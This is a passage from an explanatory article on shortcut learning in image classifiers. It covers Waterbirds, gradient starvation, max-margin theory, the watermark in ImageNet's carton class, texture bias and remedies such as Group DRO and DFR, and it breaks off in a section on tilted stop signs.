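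### Easy features come first

In the cow and camel example, the background predicted the label better than the animal did, so it made sense for a classifier to follow it. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, while the background is wrong 5% of the time. Puli and colleagues point out that the best possible classifier for the training data would therefore ignore the background. The reason trained classifiers still rely on it must lie in how training searches for a rule.

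Training settles on the background partly because networks learn simple features first, which researchers call simplicity bias. Puli and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that, in one setting, a network learns a linear function, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, before a non-linear one. Adding up the blue in a picture and subtracting the green is a weighted sum, and it would help a lot in separating oceans from forests. Telling a tern from a swallow requires recognising shapes, which may appear anywhere in the picture and at any size.

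Networks trained on Waterbirds follow this order. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7%.

Simplicity bias explains why the network learns the background first. But training goes on for hundreds of passes through the data, and as Puli and colleagues point out, the bias does not explain why the network fails to learn the more reliable feature later.

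### A model with two inputs

Suppose a very small model receives two numbers for each picture. The bird input is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and it always matches the label. The background input is +3 for water and −3 for land, and its sign matches the label in 95% of pictures. The background input is larger to represent how much easier the background is to pick up.

The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "waterbird". Both weights start at zero. The usual loss for classifiers, called cross-entropy or log-loss, converts the score into a probability for each class. The error on a picture is 1 minus the probability of the right class. Each picture's contribution to the change in a weight is proportional to its error times the size of the input that the weight multiplies.

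At the start every probability is 0.5, so every error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, the first step raises the bird weight by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For the background, 95% of the pictures push the weight up and 5% push it down, so it rises by 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.54. The background input is 3, so this increase adds 3 × 0.54 = 1.62 to the score of a picture with water.

In the table, "typical" pictures have the matching background and "exceptions" have the wrong one.

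| After step | Background adds | Bird adds | Probability of right class, typical | Probability of right class, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 86% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.27 | 90% | 16% |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.32 | 92% | 14% |
| 10 | 2.45 | 0.60 | 95% | 14% |

The bird weight grows by 0.20 in the first step, 0.07 in the second and 0.05 in the third. The bird is just as informative as before, but the background has already removed most of the error on typical pictures, and that error had been pushing the bird weight up. The exceptions still have large errors, but they are only one picture in twenty.

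This effect is called gradient starvation, and in 2021 Pezeshki and colleagues proposed it as a cause of shortcut learning. The gradient is the list of pushes on all the weights. Li, Kumar and Pathak measured the effect directly, though in text rather than images. They trained a network to detect toxic online comments and recorded the average size of the gradient over the course of training. It soon fell almost to nothing for comments where the shortcut worked, while for comments where the shortcut failed it began high and then decayed as well.

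They compared this with a generative classifier, which learns to model the comments in each class and picks the class under which a new comment is most likely. Because it has to model the whole comment, it cannot rely on one easy cue alone, and its gradient did not fade. With the same architecture and number of parameters, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative classifier and 35.7% for the ordinary one. That fits the starvation account, but the generative classifier's average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%, so the two classifiers differ in more than their use of the shortcut.

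Gradient starvation slows the learning of the bird feature but doesn't stop it. In the two-input model, the background's contribution begins to shrink soon after step 10, while the bird's keeps growing. After about 60 steps, the bird outweighs the background and the model classifies the exceptions correctly. If real networks had only these two inputs, training for longer would fix the problem.

### Memorising the exceptions

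A real photograph also contains details found in no other picture, such as a particular twig or pattern of ripples, and a large network can use them to memorise its label.

To add this to the model, we use 400 pictures, of which 20 are exceptions. Each picture gets a private input, which is 20 in that picture and 0 in all the others. The large value represents thousands of small details that together identify one photograph. Training starts again from zero with the same step size. At every step from the second on, each exception's private input adds between 0.2 and 0.3 to that picture's score, while the bird adds 0.06 or less.

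After eight steps the model classifies every training picture correctly. For an exception, the bird adds 0.47, the background subtracts 2.38 and the private input adds 2.04, for a total of 0.13 on the correct side. A new waterbird in a forest has no memorised private input, so its score is 0.47 − 2.38 = −1.91, and the model labels it "landbird". The model reached perfect training accuracy about 50 steps sooner than before, but it hadn't learned much about birds.

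The results of Sagawa and colleagues show a similar gap between training and test pictures:

| Ordinary training on Waterbirds | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Full training (300 passes) | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |

After full training, the network classifies every training picture correctly, including all the waterbirds on land, but gets 40% of the new pictures in its worst group wrong. Besides memorising training pictures, it must have learned something about birds or kept something from ImageNet, because memorising alone would have left it at about 7% correct on those new pictures.

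The middle row is evidence that memorisation is not the root of the problem. A strong penalty on large weights makes memorising difficult, but it did not make the network learn the bird. The network misclassified most of the worst group even in training, and the test result fell to 21.3%. There are so few exceptions that misclassifying them adds very little to the average loss.

### The case against the loss function

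Log-loss never reaches zero. Even when every picture is on the correct side, larger scores reduce the loss a little further, so training keeps enlarging them. Mathematicians have shown that, in linear models like the one above, the weights grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

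In the example, using the bird alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. Using the background instead takes a weight of 1/3, which gives typical pictures a score of 1 and exceptions a score of −1. A weight of 0.1 on each exception's private input adds the 2 needed to raise its score to 1. The sum of squares is then 1/9 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.31, less than a third of the sum for the bird.

The solution with the smallest sum of squares, 0.21, mixes the three kinds of input. The background contributes 0.64 and the bird 0.21, so a new exception scores −0.42, which is the wrong answer. Training for longer no longer helps, because the solution that training is approaching makes this same error.

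Puli and colleagues prove a general version. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of exceptions, d the number of inputs and B the strength of the shortcut input, where the perfect feature has strength 1 and all the other inputs are random noise. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, for large enough n, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that:

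- exceptions are rare: k < n/10;
- there is enough noise to memorise them with: d ≥ C₁ k log(3n);
- the shortcut is strong: B > C₂ √(d/k).

The model therefore does no better than chance on new exceptions. In an experiment with 1,000 training examples and 300 inputs, a shortcut of strength 10 was right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test, where it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. It had fewer weights than training examples, so this kind of memorising doesn't require an enormous network.

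If the loss causes the model to rely on the background, a different loss should help even when the data stay the same. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that penalise the model for scoring a picture too high, which makes scores more even across pictures. This discourages the shortcut because a model that relies on the background gives high scores to typical pictures and low scores to exceptions. On Waterbirds, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs each.

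This is good evidence that the loss contributes, but the title *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* goes too far. About a fifth of the worst group is still wrong with the best of the four. The theorem itself needs exceptions to be rare, which is a fact about the data, and the shortcut to be strong. In the small example, reducing the background input from 3 to 1 makes the bird contribute 0.37 and the background 0.28, and new exceptions come out right under the same loss. Settings matter too. On CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces, changing only the learning rate and the penalty on large weights moved ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. (Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both settings also keep the scores even.)

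### A proof for a network that is not linear

These calculations concern models that add up weighted inputs. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a related result for a small neural network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the standard training algorithm and adjusts the weights using one batch of examples at a time.

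Each example in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, and no weighted sum of the two does either, so XOR represents the bird. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples. Each remaining number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network has two layers, and every batch consists of fresh examples, which rules out memorisation as an explanation.

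Glasgow had earlier proved how many training steps such a network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that when the shortcut is present, about the same number of steps trains the network to follow it almost completely. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on typical examples and to 0% on exceptions.

The proof follows the weights through training. At first, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow by a constant factor at each step. Both also get an extra push, but the push for XOR is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 with 10,000 inputs. By the time the network has made any progress on XOR, it already classifies typical examples confidently by the shortcut. The errors on these examples shrink, and the growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially slow. This is the same fading as in the two-input model.

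The assumptions are demanding, requiring small starting weights, large batches and a λ that shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log(d), whereas the exceptions in Waterbirds are a fixed 5%. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar still prove that the shortcut grows early in training, but they don't prove the final result, and their simulations suggest that it doesn't hold. When exceptions were common enough, the network began to learn XOR at around step 500 and eventually classified both groups correctly, while the shortcut remained in a separate set of neurons.

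They also derive a formula, for one idealised neuron, for when XOR overtakes the shortcut. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.05, as in their simulations, the formula gives these times:

| Share of exceptions | Steps until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 370 |
| 1% | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | about 8,100 |

The proof strongly supports the claim that an easy feature can hold back a harder one in a non-linear network. It is much weaker evidence about how a ResNet50 will perform on Waterbirds, because that network has 50 layers rather than two, trains on the same pictures hundreds of times, and starts with ImageNet features that already respond to birds.

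The game-theory paper by Li and colleagues, also from 2026, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, but the two results are easier to reconcile than their summaries suggest. Li and colleagues conclude that training on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts, while small batches favour core features because their randomness can dislodge a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof needs large batches, which contain little randomness, and it covers a limited stretch of training. Li and colleagues study the long run, and they assume from the start that the network already contains one part for the shortcut and another for the core feature. In their experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour first and later came to rely mainly on the digit.

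### Does the type of network matter?

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture and combine the results layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer. There is little evidence on whether one type is less prone to shortcuts than the other.

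Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and a simpler fully connected network. They added artificial cues to the training images, using position and brightness to signal the class, and tested the networks with and without the cues. Convolutional networks relied on the cues less completely when the learning rate was low. Vision transformers ignored the real content of the images almost entirely, particularly versions without the usual information about each patch's position.

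This is a three-page abstract about inserted marks, which are a different sort of cue from a forest. The result for convolutional networks also depends on the learning rate. Choosing a network on this basis would be rash. Using a larger network does not seem to help either. When Li, Kumar and Pathak went from a ResNet50 to a ResNet152, which has three times as many layers, results on Waterbirds did not improve.

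### Is Waterbirds too artificial?

A critic could reasonably say that Waterbirds creates the failure it is supposed to measure. Its images are cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds, so a puffin can appear in a bamboo forest, the light on the bird may not match the scene, and the outline may leave a visible edge. The backgrounds come from only four kinds of place, and Sagawa and colleagues themselves chose to match bird and background in 95% of the training images.

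Similar gaps appear with unedited photographs, though the critic is right that the size of the Waterbirds gap is weak evidence about other tasks. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to tell blond hair from dark hair in CelebA, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy 41.1%, a wider gap than on Waterbirds. Hair colour is plainly visible in these pictures, so the core feature would again have been enough. But the researchers chose to pair hair colour with gender, so other pairs may give smaller gaps.

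Li and colleagues report that networks given ordinary training also lost accuracy on two other natural collections. Networks that learned to classify tissue slides from three hospitals scored 95.2% on slides from those hospitals and 78.3% on slides from a fourth. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 51.1% on familiar data to 27.5% in the worst region at a later date. These drops are large, but like the camera-trap results, they don't show what caused them.

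The natural datasets show that such failures also occur outside artificial data, and CelebA comes closest to showing the same cause. The cut-outs are still better evidence about backgrounds, because pasting the same puffin onto a lake and then onto a forest changes the background and very little else.

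## Watermarks and textures in ImageNet: what happens when a shortcut is removed

Waterbirds has one shortcut, which its designers added deliberately. Photographs collected from the web have many incidental cues, so stopping a classifier from using one may make it rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. They also discovered an unintended shortcut in ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare most image classifiers.

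### The watermark on the cartons

Many of the training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or of a contact there. None of the validation pictures of cartons has one. ResNet-50 gets 76% of all validation pictures right but only 48% of the cartons.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", because they had found that networks respond to a watermark even when its wording differs from that in the training pictures.

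| Network | Accuracy, no watermark | Change with watermark | Change on cartons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), trained on web pictures and captions | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |

Most of the 26.7-point fall probably has a cause other than the shortcut. The watermark raised the probability ResNet-50 gave to "carton" by an average of 7.6 points over all the pictures. If that is roughly the share of pictures relabelled as cartons, the other 19 points come from pictures that the watermark moved to some other wrong class, perhaps because the characters hid part of the object. The last column is better evidence of the shortcut, because ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points even though characters across a box should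 make the box harder to recognise.

### Two shortcuts in the same pictures

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to see what happens when a network has more than one shortcut available. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two match independently, so both match the car in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

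Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect that last 0.25%, so the researchers measured three gaps. Each is the difference between accuracy on the training mix and accuracy on pictures where the background, the second object, or both are unusual for the car. The table includes Group DRO, explained below, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs group labels, and the researchers tried it with labels for one cue or both.

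| Training | Accuracy on the training mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With background labels only, Group DRO cut the background gap by almost three quarters but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels only, it reduced the object gap and widened the background gap. This makes sense because balancing the backgrounds makes them useless as a cue, while the second object still matches the car 95% of the time and is easier to learn than the car's shape.

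A developer who looked only at the hardest pictures, where both cues are unusual, would have missed this. Accuracy on those pictures rises from 28.4% after ordinary training to 39.5% after Group DRO with background labels.

Methods that guess the groups instead of using labels had the same problem. Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly, then trains a second network with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. After one pass through UrbanCars, the first network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the second object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When the first network had one pass, the second network's object gap was 13.3 points, larger than the 11.2 from ordinary training. When the first network had two passes, the object gap shrank to 5.3 points but the background gap grew to 23.3.

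### Is texture a shortcut?

Texture is probably the best-known cue that ImageNet classifiers are supposed to overuse. The claim comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. Their conflict set has 1,280 pictures, made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources in 16 classes. If a network gives the shape's class n_s times and the texture's class n_t times, its shape bias is n_s/(n_s + n_t). Pictures where it gives neither class don't count.

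Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues collected about 49,000 answers from 97 people, who mostly went by shape, while the networks mostly went by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, applied the study's cue-conflict test, which uses pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, to ResNet-50 and got a texture preference of 0.77. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on stylised pictures, whose texture no longer predicted the class, and reported that it learned to use shape instead.

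Critics object to both the pictures and the formula. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues also found that the result depends on which answers the network may give. Averaged over many convolutional networks, recognition was 4% for shapes and 21% for textures when all 1,000 ImageNet classes were allowed, and 20% and 30% when the choice was restricted. Those averages imply a texture preference of 84% in the first case and 60% in the second, for the same pictures and networks. People also had trouble naming the textures, and the agreement of 88 participants was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

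*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture. The textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

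Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They blurred fine detail with a filter that preserves edges, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse 3 × 3 grid disrupts the outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and networks kept.

| | Texture reduced | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
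|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. This is plausible, but the comparison between columns is uneven. By their own measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Removing more of the texture would presumably have reduced accuracy further. Comparing rows is safer because people and networks saw the same pictures. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people did, both when texture was reduced and when parts were broken up.

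Kim and colleagues took a third approach, making separate shape pictures and texture pictures for classes that people can identify by one or the other (an hourglass by shape, a strawberry by texture). They scored each picture by one over the rank of the correct class, so second place scores 1/2. ResNet-50's texture preference on this test was 0.49, which is effectively no preference.

These results can all be true because the tests variously measure which cue wins a conflict, how much accuracy depends on each cue, and how well a network can use each cue alone. The newer work makes it hard to argue that ImageNet networks ignore shape, but it doesn't show that they would favor shape when it conflicts with texture, as in an image of a bear with the surface of a clock.

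Texture is a different kind of cue from a watermark. An elephant's skin is a core feature because it stays with the elephant wherever it stands. If a network fails on an elephant with a strange surface, the problem is more that it lacks an invariance to texture than that it relies on the background. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images depended on texture more than the others they tested, which is reasonable when the classes include fields and residential areas.

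### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest remedies change how much each group counts. Reweighting gives every group equal weight in the training loss, so in the Waterbirds dataset each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. Subsampling discards pictures until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Both methods require a group label on every training picture, so someone must already have identified the cue.

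Reweighting helps less than one might expect when a network can memorise its training pictures. In the 400-picture linear model, long training approached the max-margin solution, which is the same however much each picture counts. The reweighted model therefore still gets a new exception wrong. Subsampling to 20 typical pictures and 20 exceptions changes the solution. The background then helps on half the pictures and hurts on the other half, so its weight falls to zero. The bird contributes 0.09, and the model gets new exceptions right by a narrow margin.

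The drawback of subsampling is that it discards data. On UrbanCars, subsampling with labels for both cues shrank the accuracy gap for pictures with two unusual cues to 6.3 points, but accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation. If L_g is the average loss in group g and θ stands for the network's parameters, the objective is

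min over θ of (max over g of L_g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies the weight by e^(η·L_g), where η is a small step size and L_g is the group's loss, rescales the weights so they add to 1, and trains on the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With η = 0.1, their weights become 45% and 55% after one step, and the second group keeps gaining weight until its loss comes down.

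Group DRO also needs a group label on every training picture, and it too can fail through memorisation, since a network that has memorised the exceptions has a low training loss in every group. On UrbanCars, Group DRO with labels for both cues correctly classified 75.2% of the pictures with two unusual cues, against 28.4% for ordinary training. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports a much smaller gain on NICO, a collection of animal photographs whose test pictures show unfamiliar settings. Average accuracy there rose from 75.9% to 77.6% with Group DRO.

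### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, needs no group labels but does need training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. It looks for a rule that is equally well calibrated in all of them. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e, and let w be a number that multiplies all the network's scores. IRM keeps w at 1 and minimises

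Σ_e [ R_e + λ (dR_e/dw)² ].

The second term penalizes the rule if stretching the scores would lower the loss in one environment and shrinking them would lower it in another, because the slopes are then not zero.

In the coloured digits, colour was right 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape was right 75% of the time in both. A colour rule with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first set and underconfident in the second, so its slopes are 0.087 and −0.087. A shape rule with 75% confidence has the right confidence for both sets, so its slopes are zero. The colour rule has the lower average loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so the shape rule has the better overall score only if λ is larger than about 20.

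The environments also have to differ in how often the shortcut agrees with the label. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both sets, the colour rule would have had no penalty either, and IRM would have chosen it. Waterbirds comes as a single training set, so a developer would first have to find a way to split it into environments that differ in this way.

### Retraining only the last layer

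The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves the earlier layers alone and retrains the last one on a small, group-balanced held-out set. It assumes that the network has already learned features for both the bird and the background but weights them badly. It needs group labels only for the held-out pictures.

Zheng and colleagues tried to do without group labels altogether. Their method collects held-out pictures that the network labels "waterbird", some rightly and some wrongly, and searches for a small set of features that would produce that answer for both kinds. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

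(loss on the real pictures) / (loss on the shared features alone),

which makes those features less useful for the prediction. The reasoning is that features shared by different classes can't define either of them. But some landbirds really do look like waterbirds, so the shared features may include parts of the bird. On chest X-rays the method still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the search with a random choice of features, so finding the shortcut can't be the whole reason that it works.

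In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues leave even the last layer unchanged. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, to convert the features into a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. They find the entries that correlate most with the unwanted cue, set the top 1% to zero and convert the list back into features. To do this, they need to know the cue and label some pictures for it. With 25 labelled pictures per group on Waterbirds, the method beat DFR for ResNet-50 but did worse for AlexNet, a much older network, where it scored 41.2% in the worst group against DFR's 58.4%.

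### Editing the training pictures

Targeted augmentation changes the cue directly. A developer who knows about the watermark can add it at random to training pictures of every class, so that it no longer predicts "carton". This doesn't require group labels, but the developer has to know what the cue is and have a program that can alter it.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50. Adding watermarks to the training images reduced the accuracy lost on ImageNet-W from 25.4 points to 5.8. It also reduced the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 points to 14, which means the model relied less on the watermark. Changing textures by style transfer reduced the loss on stylised pictures from 69.4 points to 64.0 but increased the boost on cartons to 36. Replacing backgrounds also increased that boost to 36.

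They present these rises as more cases of a remedy for one shortcut strengthening another. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of each class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points amounts to three pictures of cartons. Several of the other increases they report on ImageNet are a few tenths of a point or less. The UrbanCars results, where gaps doubled and tripled, are much stronger evidence for their claim.

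"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" proposes a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture shows, and this estimate sets the weight given to each layer. On UrbanCars, the method kept all three gaps below 6 points with 96.7% accuracy on the training mix. On ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy loss on stylised pictures only to 61.0 points, so most of the loss remained. The method also requires the developer to list every shortcut in advance.

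### Classifying by modelling the whole picture

A generative classifier needs no groups, environments or list of cues. Li, Kumar and Pathak built theirs from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They trained one model to do this given the class. To classify a picture x, they add random noise ε, ask the model to predict the noise for each possible class y, and choose the class with the smallest average error:

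answer = the y that minimises the average of ‖predicted noise(x + noise, y) − ε‖².

Averaging over several noise samples makes the estimate steadier.

Modelling the whole picture does not always help. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared simple linear versions of the two approaches on artificial data. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative version gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative version did worse than the ordinary classifier on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers seem to rely on whatever feature predicts the class most consistently, which helps when that feature is the object itself, such as the bird, rather than a shortcut.

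They are also slow, because the model has to run several times for every class. That is manageable for two kinds of bird but not for ImageNet's thousand classes. Li, Kumar and Pathak say the amount of computation required is currently impractical.

### The Waterbirds results side by side

Published results on Waterbirds are hard to compare because "ordinary training" varies so much from one study to another.

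| Remedy | Study | Starting network | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier | Li, Kumar and Pathak | From scratch | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Li, Kumar and Pathak | From scratch | 32.2% | 32.9% |
| DFR, class labels only | Li, Kumar and Pathak | From scratch | 32.2% | 31.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Zheng and colleagues | Pretrained | 80.3% | 86.7% |
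| DFR, class labels only | Zheng and colleagues | Pretrained | 80.3% | 90.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | Zheng and colleagues | Pretrained | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| Subsampling, 25 labels per group | Ahsan and colleagues | Pretrained | 67.9% | 59.0% |
| DFR, 25 labels per group | Ahsan and colleagues | Pretrained | 67.9% | 78.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 25 labels per group | Ahsan and colleagues | Pretrained | 67.9% | 83.3% |

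The generative classifier has by far the largest gain, but it only reaches the level at which Zheng and colleagues' ordinary pretrained network starts. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained everything from scratch to make their comparison fair. That is sensible for studying the method, but a developer choosing a bird classifier would start from a pretrained network.

DFR added 10 points in one study and nothing in another. One likely reason is that retraining the last layer can only select among features the network already has, and ImageNet pretraining provides good ones for birds. Another is that Zheng and colleagues retrained on half of the Waterbirds validation set, where each class is split evenly between land and water. They didn't give DFR group labels, but the data were already balanced as if someone had used them, so the 90% is a poor guide to what DFR can do without such labels. On the CelebA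 faces, DFR reached 72.2% in the worst group, while the newer ShortcutProbe reached 83.4%.

### Do the remedies work elsewhere?

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets. They built most of the pairs from collections with labelled attributes, such as an object's colour and size, which let them make an attribute predict the class in training, make some of its values rare, or leave some values out. They also combined these shifts, and used three real collections of camera-trap pictures, satellite images and tissue slides.

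The figures below are average accuracies, not worst-group ones. All the remedies used the small network ResNet18.

| Method | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pretrained | Real collections, from scratch | Real collections, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
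| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| Plain ResNet50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Plain vision transformer | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |

IRM did worse than plain training in every column, and Group DRO made little difference on the controlled shifts. The comparison assumes that the developer knows nothing about the test data. This puts methods designed to use such knowledge at a disadvantage, but developers usually lack it outside a benchmark too.

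AutoAugment applies varied, general edits to the training pictures and doesn't target any particular cue. It did much better than the specialised remedies on the controlled shifts. Jeon and colleagues conclude that such augmentation performs best overall on both synthetic and real data. Their real-data results support this less well, because all four augmentation methods did slightly worse than plain ResNet18 without pretraining, and the best average with pretraining came from a plain vision transformer.

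Jeon and colleagues also report that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others. This seems to contradict the UrbanCars results, but they combined one misleading correlation with other kinds of shift, such as missing colours, and never put two misleading correlations in the same training set. They therefore didn't test for the problem that Li, Evtimov and colleagues found.

### When a plain pretrained model is enough

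On the real collections, a plain pretrained ResNet50 did better than Group DRO, IRM and most of the other specialised remedies applied to ResNet18. Pretraining mattered more than size. When trained from scratch, larger ResNets did worse on average than ResNet18, and even with pretraining, ResNet101 was no better than ResNet50. A developer who has a good pretrained network but no group labels would therefore do well to try that network with ordinary augmentation before more elaborate methods.

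This works only if pretraining taught the network the core feature but not the same shortcut. In the study by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, some pretrained models relied on backgrounds more than a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet. When a picture's background came from a random class instead of its own, accuracy fell by 5.4 points for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, and by 10.4 points for one pretrained on 3.6 billion images with only its last layer retrained.

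More data didn't remove the watermark shortcut either. CLIP's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points when the researchers added the watermark. They also found watermarked pictures of cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion web images used to train some versions of CLIP.

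## The tilted stop sign: why a change of angle defeats a recogniser

When a lorry knocks a stop sign sideways, only the sign's angle changes, so a classifier that then fails to recognise it probably hasn't learned to ignore the angle. Nearly all photographed signs stand upright, so the classifier has little chance to learn this.

"Tilt" here means a turn in the plane of the picture, like the movement of a clock hand. A sign looks narrower when it faces away from the camera, and some of the experiments below changed that angle instead.

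### Filters slide but do not turn

Many sign recognisers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of weights. At every position, the network multiplies each pixel under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the results.

A three-by-three filter has −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Dark pixels count as 0 and bright ones as 1. With the bright side on the right, the filter gives 3 on a vertical edge and 2 on a diagonal one. On a horizontal edge it gives 0, because the left and right columns cancel out.

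A convolutional network applies the same filter weights across the whole image, so once it has learned to detect a vertical edge in one place, it can detect one everywhere. If the sign moves 50 pixels to the left, the filter's responses move with it and otherwise hardly change. Convolution does nothing similar for angles, so when the sign tilts, the responses change in size as well as position.

An ideal edge filter measures how steeply brightness rises in one direction, so when the edge turns by θ, the response drops to cos θ of its full value. That is 0.97 at 15°, 0.87 at 30°, 0.71 at 45° and zero at 90°. The small filter above comes close, with 2/3 of its full response at 45°.

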